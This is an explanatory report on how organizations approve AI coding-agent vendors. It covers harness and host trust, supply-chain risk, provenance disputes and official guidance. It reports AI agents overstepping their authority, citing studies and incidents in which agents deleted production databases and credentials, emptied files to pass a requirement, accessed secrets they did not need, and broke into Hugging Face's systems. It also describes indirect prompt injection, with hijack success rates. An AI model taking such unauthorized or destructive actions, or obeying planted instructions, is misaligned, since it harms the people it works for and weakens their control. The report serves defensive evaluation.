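# How organizations decide which AI agent vendors may execute code on their machines

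## What happens when an AI agent runs code on a company's machine?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in steps. The most important tool here is the command line, which lets an agent run programs, edit files and contact other computers, much as an employee at a terminal can. Software developers are the main users of well-known agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Agents have also spread beyond software firms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies from five countries, describes their growing role in critical infrastructure and defence. An organization that picks an agent vendor is therefore picking whose software, model and updates may act on its machines.

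### One small job, from request to command

Suppose a developer opens a terminal in a project's folder, starts an agent and types "fix the failing tests". (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works.) The program the developer started is the harness, which is ordinary software that passes text to the model, runs the commands the model generates and applies permission rules. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

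The harness runs under the developer's account, so by default the operating system gives it the same access as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a typical laptop, that includes the source code, the keys that log the developer in to servers, passwords saved in configuration files and the company's internal network. Someone can restrict this access by setting up a sandbox, which limits the files, network and credentials a process can reach and is enforced outside the model.

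The harness then assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of how Codex works, lists the prompt's contents: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the sandbox, the name of the working folder and finally the user's request. The harness sends all of this to the inference host, the party whose computers run the model, so some text leaves the laptop before any command runs.

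The model's reply is also text, either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command with its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness checks the request against the permission mode, the setting that decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. If the command passes, the harness starts it as a new process under the developer's account, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, and Bolin notes that one user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

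Anthropic's guide breaks this job into six steps, from running the tests to rerunning them after the edit. The table groups those steps, adds two that often follow, and lists what each can reach on a laptop without a sandbox.

| Step | Can read | Can change | Sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Anything the developer's account can open, including stored keys | Test databases, temporary files, whatever the test code touches | Test output to the inference host, plus any connection the test code makes |
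| Search and read source files | Code, comments, documentation | Nothing | The text of each file opened |
| Edit the files | The files concerned | Source code, but also build scripts and configuration | The results of the edit |
| Install a missing package and test again | Public package registries | Installed libraries | Requests to the registry, plus whatever the package's install script transmits |
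| Push the fix to the shared repository | The developer's access token | Code that colleagues and build servers use | The changed code |

Even running the tests executes the project's code and every library that code loads, but the model receives only the output. If a failing test prints a password in its error message, the password goes to the inference host with the next request. Claude Code also saves each session, including tool results, as a plain-text file in the developer's home folder, so the password is stored there too.

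An agent's actions can reach furthest through the build system, which at many companies tests and deploys new code automatically whenever someone pushes it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) points out that these pipelines often hold production credentials and deployment permissions that the agent lacks. An agent that can edit a build script and trigger the pipeline can use those credentials and permissions, even if the agent itself runs in a tight sandbox. Goel calls this privilege amplification.

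Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, observes that even for a job as small as fixing a test, an agent needs a network connection, credentials and some way to hand back the work. Those are also the three ways the agent can do harm. Removing all three would make it safe, but it could no longer do the job.

### Where the commands run, and where the model runs

Vendors also offer agents that run in the vendor's own cloud. The developer types the same request, but the harness and its commands run on a remote machine that holds a copy of the project. The agent then can't reach the developer's home folder or personal keys, and it can't reach the internal network unless the company opens a route to it. But the source code is now on computers outside the company, along with any tokens the company provided so that the agent could install packages and push its work.

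Every command an agent runs on a remote machine inherits that machine's permissions. In one of Goel's scenarios, an agent serves a whole company under a single corporate identity. An employee without access to a repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it, and so can an intruder who has taken over that employee's account.

Where the model runs is a separate choice. Codex lets the user set the address it sends prompts to, and any server that follows the same interface will work. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as model-agnostic. A company could keep OpenAI's harness and use it with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) anyone can download. If the company ran that model on its own servers, its prompts, files and test output would stay on its own machines.

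Hosting the model in-house solves a confidentiality problem but not the other risks. The commands still run under the developer's account, the harness and its extensions can still open their own connections to the outside, and the model still behaves as its maker trained it to. In-house hosting removes only one party from the fairly long list of those the company must trust.

### The parties a company trusts

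- The model developer trained the model and so shaped which commands it asks for, and in what circumstances.
- The harness vendor wrote the program that executes those commands. If the harness updates itself, the vendor can change that program after the company has approved it.
- The inference host receives the full text of every session and sends back the tool calls. This second role is easy to overlook. A harness runs the command it receives, and it ordinarily has no means of checking that the command came unaltered from the model the customer chose.
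- Extension authors write the plug-ins, skills and tool servers that people add to an agent. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tool servers from other people must enforce their own limits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of malicious tools published under names that resemble legitimate ones, and add that agents tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions.
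- The authors of any text the agent reads belong here too. For the failing test, that might include whoever wrote the project's README, a bug report or a web page that turned up in a search. These people have no contract with the company, which usually does not know who they are.

One firm may fill the first three roles, as Anthropic does when a customer uses Claude Code with a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. The roles may also be split among three firms in three countries.

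### Four ways harm arises

In the simplest case, the vendor, or a government with power over it, uses the harness, the model or an update against the customer. The vendor does not need to break in, because the customer has already installed its software and given it an employee's authority.

An honest vendor can also be compromised. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker breaks into the vendor's systems, or into a component the vendor depends on, and customers install the result in good faith. The joint guidance gives a realistic hypothetical example in which a company lets an agent handle procurement with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The customer may at first be unable to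 tell this from an attack by the vendor itself, but the defences differ, because screening out distrusted vendors does not protect the customer when an attacker breaks into a trusted one.

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the vendor. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the technique to an old weakness in computer security, in which systems do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A model receives the developer's request, the harness's rules and the contents of a README as one stream of text. It has learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference.

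How often hijacking works depends heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. In NIST's tests of a Claude model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks that testers wrote specifically for that model succeeded 81%. Repeating attacks raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

Those figures are out of date, but attacks still succeed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents as successful, and a stricter rule-based check counted 15.4%. Results varied widely between models, since some were several generations old. Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5, as given in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, are far better. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the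 success rate was 2.0% after fifteen attempts in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan. Buyers therefore have good reason to care which model an agent uses, but even a low success rate matters because an attacker can plant text in a great many places with almost no effort or expense.

The fourth way involves no attacker. The agent does the job but also oversteps, which *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) defines as taking an action that the user did not authorize, even by implication, and that either changes something or reads from a sensitive place. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of the production passwords along with the rubbish. The study covered about 7,500 trials of 500 such scenarios, with the approval step switched off. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on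 the product and model. OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. One Claude model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending only on the harness, so a buyer cannot judge this risk from the model alone.

Better models have not clearly eliminated harmful side effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, tested agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 and found that they completed 95% of tasks correctly but only 37% without a designated side effect. In one task, the user wanted a script that merged one file into another and could run repeatedly without duplicating text. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier agents had caused harm, so the 37% figure is not an everyday rate. These findings still show that users can learn little from a correct result about what else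 the agent did. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents also make more ordinary mistakes, modifying unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks.

Agents have also caused real losses. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased the production database and backup of the company PocketOS in 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own evaluations. The best-known overstep of 2026 was a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during OpenAI's internal tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI called the behaviour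 unintended and noted that the models were running without the safeguards on its public products.

### Least privilege, and why an agent is not ordinary software

All four kinds of harm depend on what the agent's process is allowed to read, change and send. The standard response in computer security is least privilege, which NIST's glossary defines as restricting users and processes "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". Fixing the failing test requires write access to one project, the ability to run the test command and perhaps a connection to one package registry. It does not require the developer's server keys or the right to deploy to production, but the agent has both because the developer does.

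Goel tested whether an agent would use access it didn't need, running a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 ten times per scenario. Without defences, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs when reading and writing files would have been enough. When the environment contained secrets, it accessed them in every run. Ten runs of a home-made agent are weak evidence of the rate in a commercial product, but they suggest that an agent will not reliably avoid using access it doesn't need.

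The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A security team can install a version of a payroll program, watch which files and servers it uses, and write rules to match, because the vendor fixed the program's behaviour when building it. An agent composes its commands during the job. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives an example in which installing packages requires network access and permission to write to the library folder, while the tests that follow should have neither. No single fixed rule fits both steps, and nobody knows in advance when the agent will move from one to the other. A trial run doesn't reliably show what the agent will do later. According to the joint guidance, identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding text and environment vary.

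Many firms were relaxed about agents at first because employees, who are also unpredictable, had long had the same access. But an agent may obey a line in a README asking for the server keys, which an employee would not normally do, and it can run dozens of commands a minute while a developer tries to keep up. Careful instructions can't make up for these differences. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code compresses long conversations into a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the session, such as one not to touch the production database.

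The six agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, an agent running under a developer's full account has too much access.

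## How does an organization approve or refuse an agent vendor?

Most organizations approve or refuse agent vendors using a process they built for buying cloud software. Cloud software customers send data to the vendor, so reviewers ask whether the vendor will look after it. An agent vendor's program also runs commands on the customer's machine. Reviewers who use the old form learn a lot about the vendor's servers but little about what the agent will do on a laptop.

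### Who asks and who signs

The request usually comes from a developer or team lead who has tried an agent and wants it for work. They describe the product, its purpose and the data it will touch, and a manager agrees to carry the cost. Four departments then look at the request:

- Security staff ask what the agent can reach, how the vendor protects its own systems, and whether an administrator can fix the settings on every laptop at once.
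- The data protection officer asks which personal data goes to the inference host, in which country, and which subcontractors also receive it. European law requires a written agreement with any company that processes personal data on the customer's behalf.
- Lawyers read the contract for liability, notice of security breaches and the vendor's right to change the terms.
- Procurement staff negotiate the price, check sanctions lists and ask whether an existing supplier sells something similar. The answer is often yes. In *AI Insights*, its guidance for its own developers (updated December 2025), the UK government describes a market in which all the largest cloud companies offer coding assistants.

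In a small firm, the chief technology officer may do all four jobs in an afternoon, while a bank may take months and send the result to a risk committee. When departments split the work, each approves its own part and perhaps nobody takes responsibility for the whole. If an agent deletes a production database, the contract may still be sound and no personal data may have leaked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore advise organizations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

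Organizations that approve an agent usually add it to a list of approved software. The product name alone is not enough, because the same harness can run with a different model on a different company's servers. A useful entry also specifies the account type, the inference host, which permission modes and extensions staff may use, and on which projects.

An organization can run a limited pilot instead of fully approving or refusing a vendor. A few dozen volunteers use the agent on unimportant projects for some weeks, and the reviewers then decide whether to widen its access. The six agencies recommend this approach, with access and autonomy expanded in phases and reduced after failures.

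A pilot can find common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose 30 developers each run 20 sessions a week for four weeks, or 2,400 sessions in total. If the agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions, the pilot has only about a one in five chance of catching it. If the firm then rolls the agent out to 3,000 developers at the same rate of use, it should expect about six disasters a week. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour when someone is evaluating them.

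A refusal may cover the whole product or only its use with certain data, and sometimes it is a request that nobody answers. Many agents never reach a reviewer. A developer can install one in a minute and pay for it personally, so procurement staff see no invoice.

### What the usual evidence attests

Reviewers ask for much the same documents whatever the vendor sells. The table compares the usual ones with the four ways harm arises.

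| Evidence | Who vouches | Vendor acts against customer | Attacker compromises vendor | Agent hijacking | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Independent accountants | Slight help | Main use | No | No |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Certification body | No | Slight help | Indirect | Indirect |
| Security questionnaire | The vendor | The vendor's word | The vendor's word | If the buyer asks | If the buyer asks |
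| Penetration test | Testers the vendor hires | No | Main use | If in scope | Rarely |
| Retention and no-training terms | The contract | Limits lawful use of data | Leaves less to steal | No | No |

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months, so Type 2 is the better report to request.

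The vendor's managers write the description of the system that the accountants examine, so they have a lot of say over what the report covers. Buyers tend to skip this description. For an agent vendor, the systems that build and publish updates to the harness matter most, since an intruder there could reach every customer's laptop. A report that covers only the vendor's web service may leave them out. The managers can also exclude subcontractors, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. Near the end, the report normally lists controls that the customer must operate for the vendor's own controls to work.

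ISO 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how a company manages its AI work. Auditors check that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and corrects its mistakes. A certified vendor has probably thought about hijacking and overstepping, but the standard sets no minimum score for either. The certificates would therefore not reflect the large gaps that Qu and colleagues found between harnesses running the same model.

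A buyer can ask a vendor about anything in a questionnaire. Standard questionnaires, such as the one from the Cloud Security Alliance, have hundreds of questions, most of them written for cloud services, and vendors commonly answer with stock replies. The buyer therefore does better to add a few questions whose answers can be checked: how often attacks hijacked the current version in testing, who ran the tests, and whether an administrator can turn off the mode in which the agent acts without approval. The answers carry more weight if the contract includes them, because a false answer is then a breach.

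For a penetration test, the vendor hires security specialists to attack its product for a fixed time and gives customers a summary. The result depends on what the vendor and the testers count as a flaw, which is harder to decide for agents than for most software. The security firm NCC Group studied Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they run on developers' own machines. Its researcher Alex Plaskett argues that the line between behaviour the vendor intends and a real vulnerability has often been unclear, according to *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026). For example, a harness might run a project's setup script as soon as the user marks the folder as trusted. If the vendor regards that as a feature, the summary customers receive may not mention it.

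Retention terms set how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, and no-training terms forbid it to train models on them. Both are useful, but they apply only to text the vendor has received and don't restrict the commands an agent runs. They also don't exempt the vendor from court orders or government demands. Business contracts usually contain both terms, while consumer accounts often have weaker ones, so a developer who logs in to a personal account on a work laptop can fall outside the organization's negotiated terms. The terms also don't cover copies on the customer's side, such as the plain-text session files that Claude Code saves.

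OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security checklists, recommends checking what a tool sends from the machine. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* advises turning on request logging or inspecting the tool's outgoing traffic through a network proxy. For classified, regulated or highly sensitive code, it suggests a tool that the organization hosts itself or keeps off the internet entirely.

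A vendor can supply the whole bundle of documents, and the buyer may still know very little about the risks of hijacking and overstepping. Published test results and the buyer's own trials are better evidence about those risks than any certificate. None of these documents would expose a vendor that means harm.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

Since late 2025, security bodies and governments have published a lot of advice on agents that can execute code. Most of it covers how to confine an agent once an organization has it, and much less helps organizations choose between vendors.

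The list reviewers are most likely to consult is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the ten headings: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Unexpected code execution is the most relevant here, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as agents generating or running unsafe code without proper isolation or review. OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, summarizes as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task needs. Least privilege, by contrast, limits what an agent can access.

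Three of the four harms fit easily under these headings. The fourth, a vendor choosing to act against its customer, has no heading of its own, so a reviewer who turns the list into a questionnaire could finish it without raising that possibility.

The cheat sheet is more practical and names products such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin. OWASP asks organizations to run such agents in a sandbox, give them short-lived credentials for the task at hand, keep a list of approved tool servers, and watch for changes to tool definitions. Whoever runs a tool server can change a tool's definition after the customer has approved it, so approving an extension covers only one version. OWASP also wants a record of who approved each AI-made change and which tool and model version were involved. This affects the choice of vendor, because a customer can keep that record only if the product reveals which model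 it used.

In the United States, NIST has announced several projects on AI agents but finished little that a buyer could apply to them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February and covers voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent identity and security testing. NIST collected comments on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April. It was still working on identity in late October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in a series. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December.

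Reviewers do not yet have a finished set of NIST security controls for AI agents. US federal agencies choose their controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still only proposed in October 2026, and the one outline available for download covered predictive AI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A reviewer who searches only for "AI agents" will miss the newer American documents.

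NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. It is aimed mainly at companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy them. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A buyer could reasonably ask whether the vendor has committed to them, since customers would want to know if the model they use broke out of its limits in the vendor's own tests.

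The joint guidance from the six cyber agencies comes closest to purchasing advice, because it marks the parts that organizations may want to consult when choosing agents. It asks them to:

- verify that third-party components come from trusted sources, and keep a registry of them;
- restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and check regularly that these are secure;
- consult the US guidance on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a product, when buying an agent;
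- make sure they can return to an earlier version that behaved well.

These steps mostly address compromised vendors and components. On the remaining risks, the agencies write that gaps in current testing methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably, and that organizations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until standards mature.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in interim recommendations published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorization. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises firms to ask first how much autonomy a task needs, name who is responsible for the agent's operation, make sure they can halt it immediately, and not rely solely on the safeguards in the model or the harness. Therefore, if a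 vendor's case for approval is that its model refuses dangerous commands, the reviewer still needs to know what the customer can enforce from outside the model and harness. Greenberg describes earlier guidance in which the NCSC judged an agent unready for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended that organizations validate third-party tools and regularly test their agents with simulated attacks.

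Approval can also come with rules for staff who use the tool. Defra, the British environment department, tells its developers to list the sensitive files an assistant should skip and to keep automatic scanning for leaked passwords on. It applies the rule about secrets to any tool that can read files or the terminal.

### How Amazon and Microsoft decided

From the guidance one might expect security to settle these decisions. At two of the largest buyers, other considerations weighed heavily.

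Amazon makes its own coding agent, Kiro. In November 2025 its managers urged employees to use Kiro and wrote in a memo, "we do not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools" (Tangermann, *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*). *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that by February 2026 engineers needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production work, even though Amazon had invested $8 billion in Claude Code's maker, Anthropic. Villpress, citing Business Insider, says nearly 1,500 employees endorsed an internal forum request to approve the tool. Some found it absurd to be expected to recommend Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers while Amazon discouraged them from using it.

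In May, Amazon relented and opened Claude Code to all corporate employees, with Codex access scheduled for 12 May, according to The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees*. Orosz (2026), in the software industry newsletter *The Pulse*, attributes the original restriction to Amazon's wish to improve Kiro.

One part of the reversal matters for security. Both tools reach their models through Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running AI models, and a spokesperson said this standard route removed the need for separate approvals. Amazon therefore runs the models on its own infrastructure, which helps with confidentiality but, like any in-house hosting, does not by itself prevent an agent from being hijacked or overstepping its authority.

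Microsoft began opening Claude Code to employees in December 2025, including developers, project managers and designers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. News came in May 2026 that Microsoft was cancelling most of those licences and moving staff to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent from its own subsidiary. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that the official reason was consolidation, but its sources pointed to savings before the end of the financial year. Copilot CLI still lacked some of Claude Code's features and was less popular with the staff who had to switch. Angelo's *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (2026) treats the episode as a sign that heavy use of these tools can cost more than the employees.

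None of these accounts gives a security failing in Claude Code as the reason for Microsoft's withdrawal. Another company that copied the decision as a precaution would be copying a budget and a product strategy. The reverse holds for Amazon, whose approval in May is weak evidence that the tools are safe, since the pressure came from engineers who wanted to work faster. (Alibaba's ban on Claude Code raises the separate question of a vendor's country.)

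Few buyers make a competing agent, but most have a weaker commercial reason to favor one vendor. A firm that already pays a large cloud company, for example, will find that company's agent cheaper to add and quicker to approve. That can be a good reason to choose it, but if the firm records a commercial choice as a security finding, the next reviewer will rely on a check that nobody made.

### Does refusal only drive use out of sight?

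People who argue for approving agents often say that staff will use them anyway, so a refusal only hides the risk. Surveys seem to support this. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, June 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, October 2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month.

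These figures need discounting. Most surveys of unapproved AI use come from companies that sell security or workplace software and stand to gain when managers worry. TechRadar published the June article under the name of PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, and the October article under Ricoh, which sells office equipment and IT services. Both articles concern AI tools in general, so someone who pastes a paragraph into ChatGPT on a phone counts as an unapproved user without having let an agent run commands on a company server.

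Even taken at face value, the surveys don't test whether refusal causes hidden use. That would require comparing firms that refuse with similar firms that approve, or measuring use at one firm before and after a ban. A count of people who break the rules can't separate the effect of the rules from the appeal of the tools. If anything, Hale's article suggests a different explanation, because it describes employees working around company tools while their employers bring in more AI than ever. Unapproved use evidently continues even when companies approve some tools, perhaps because those tools are worse than the ones staff want.

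Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. If that is right, some of the people who can refuse a tool are among those least inclined to wait for a review.

Amazon is a rare case where evidence of how staff respond to a restriction doesn't come from a survey. Close to 1,500 employees argued against the restriction on a forum their managers could read, and they won. Some of their colleagues may have quietly used Claude Code anyway, though nobody has published a count. Still, the episode contradicts the strong claim that refusal leads only to concealment. It also shows the limits of offering a substitute, since Amazon's engineers had Kiro all along and kept asking for something else.

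A refusal is also easier to enforce against an agent than against a chatbot. An employee can use a chatbot on a personal phone, where the company can't see it. An agent that fixes a company's code needs that code and a place to run commands, usually a company laptop or server. If the company manages its laptops, it can block the installation or at least list the agents already installed. This works less well where developers administer their own machines, as many do, and it fails if someone copies the code to a home computer.

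OWASP observes that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance switched on, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and little supervision. A firm that approves a product expecting a person to confirm each command may have approved something quite different from what its staff are running.

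## How can a buyer tell who made an agent and the model inside it?

A reviewer who adds an agent to the approved list usually wants to record where it comes from. That involves four facts: who owns the vendor, who trained the model's weights, who hosts the model and who maintains the harness. Recording a single country is therefore often wrong. The owner's government may be able to compel the vendor to act, and the model's developer, the host and the maintainer each have some control over the commands that run.

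The table gives the four facts for three setups. In the second, a German company runs a Qwen model, made by the Chinese firm Alibaba, on its own servers.

| Setup | Vendor's owner | Who trained the weights | Host | Harness maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a Claude model on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic, independent (US) | Anthropic (US) | Anthropic (US) | Anthropic (US) |
| Codex with a Qwen model on the buyer's servers | OpenAI, independent (US) | Alibaba (China) | The buyer (Germany) | OpenAI (US) |
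| Cursor with its Composer 2 model, March 2026 | Anysphere, then independent (US) | Moonshot AI (China), then Anysphere (US) | Fireworks AI (US) | Anysphere (US) |

A harness can also be based on another company's software. Alibaba adapted its command-line agent, Qwen Code, from Google's Gemini CLI, and Anysphere built the Cursor editor on Microsoft's open-source VS Code. Cursor's menu offers models from several developers, so two colleagues using the same approved program may be running models from different countries.

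### How Cursor's base model became public

Anysphere, a San Francisco company, released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as the flagship model for Cursor, its code editor with a built-in agent. The launch material presented the model as Cursor's own and named no outside model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. A developer posting as Fynn then noticed an internal identifier in responses from Cursor's servers. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that the identifier referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

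Moonshot confirmed on 20 March that Cursor had built on its Kimi K2.5 model with further training. In a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission of Kimi K2.5 from Cursor's announcement "a miss" and said the company would be clearer about provenance in later announcements.

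Cursor also answered that most of the work was its own. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on training Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. That figure is a poor guide to how much a model inherits from its base. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) describes as starting from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, with Cursor's own training now 85% of the total. If Cursor counted the same way both times, Moonshot's share fell from about 25% to 15%, although both models started from the same weights.

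The discovery depended on luck, because Fynn would have had nothing to notice if Anysphere had given the model a neutral internal name. Nobody knows how many other products have a base model that their customers haven't heard of. Moonshot's licence might have forced Anysphere to disclose the model. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, it requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. But that rule protects Moonshot, which was content with the arrangement, and Cursor's customers had no right to enforce it.

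The owner changed next, when SpaceX completed its all-stock purchase of Anysphere on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor may also soon stop relying on Moonshot's weights, since it is now training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company that approved Cursor in early March and never checked again would have missed both the Chinese base model and the new American owner.

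### What Congress learned by asking

On 29 April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to the chief executives of Anysphere and Airbnb. The committees asked which Chinese-made models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what they had discussed with the Chinese providers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In late July the committees sent a similar letter to the food delivery company DoorDash.

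Nothing suggests the committees used a technical method to pick these companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the previous October that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang had posted on X that the company handed lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). Anysphere's use was already public because of Fynn. The inquiry therefore reveals little about companies that used such models and kept quiet.

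The committees published their findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and shows that the committees learned a good deal by asking. Airbnb ran customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in ways it considered non-trivial, meaning that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken a law.

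This use is hard to trace because a company can download open weights without paying or signing a contract. In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) point out that someone can then adapt the model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. By March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission.

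Airbnb replied that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". It added that it used a limited number of Chinese ones, all open-source, and only through approved providers based in the United States, which kept data and operations separate. The second part of the reply is a statement about hosting, and it is a good answer to the worry that a Chinese company might read customers' messages. It doesn't address who trained the weights. The first part is harder to assess, because "overwhelmingly" could refer to the number of models, the number of requests or the money spent. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, maintains that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. (Whether a model's origin makes it less safe is a separate question.)

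Airbnb's statement appeared in a Reuters story of November 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use (2026)*. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage such use without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

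Any such rule would have to define a Chinese model, and Composer 2 is the obvious test case. Its starting weights came from Beijing, but an American company did about three quarters of the training and an American host ran it. If Composer 2 counts, every firm whose developers select it in Cursor uses Chinese AI, and most of those firms could have learned this only from the news. If it doesn't count, a company could avoid disclosure by training a Chinese model a little further. The definition already matters in practice for products built with DeepSeek's models, which a US Department of Homeland Security order covers.

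### The owner, the host and the harness

Three of the four facts are reasonably easy to check. Company registers, stock exchange filings and press reports show who owns a vendor, at least for large firms. Ownership can change, so a contract should require the vendor to announce a change of control and let the customer leave if one happens.

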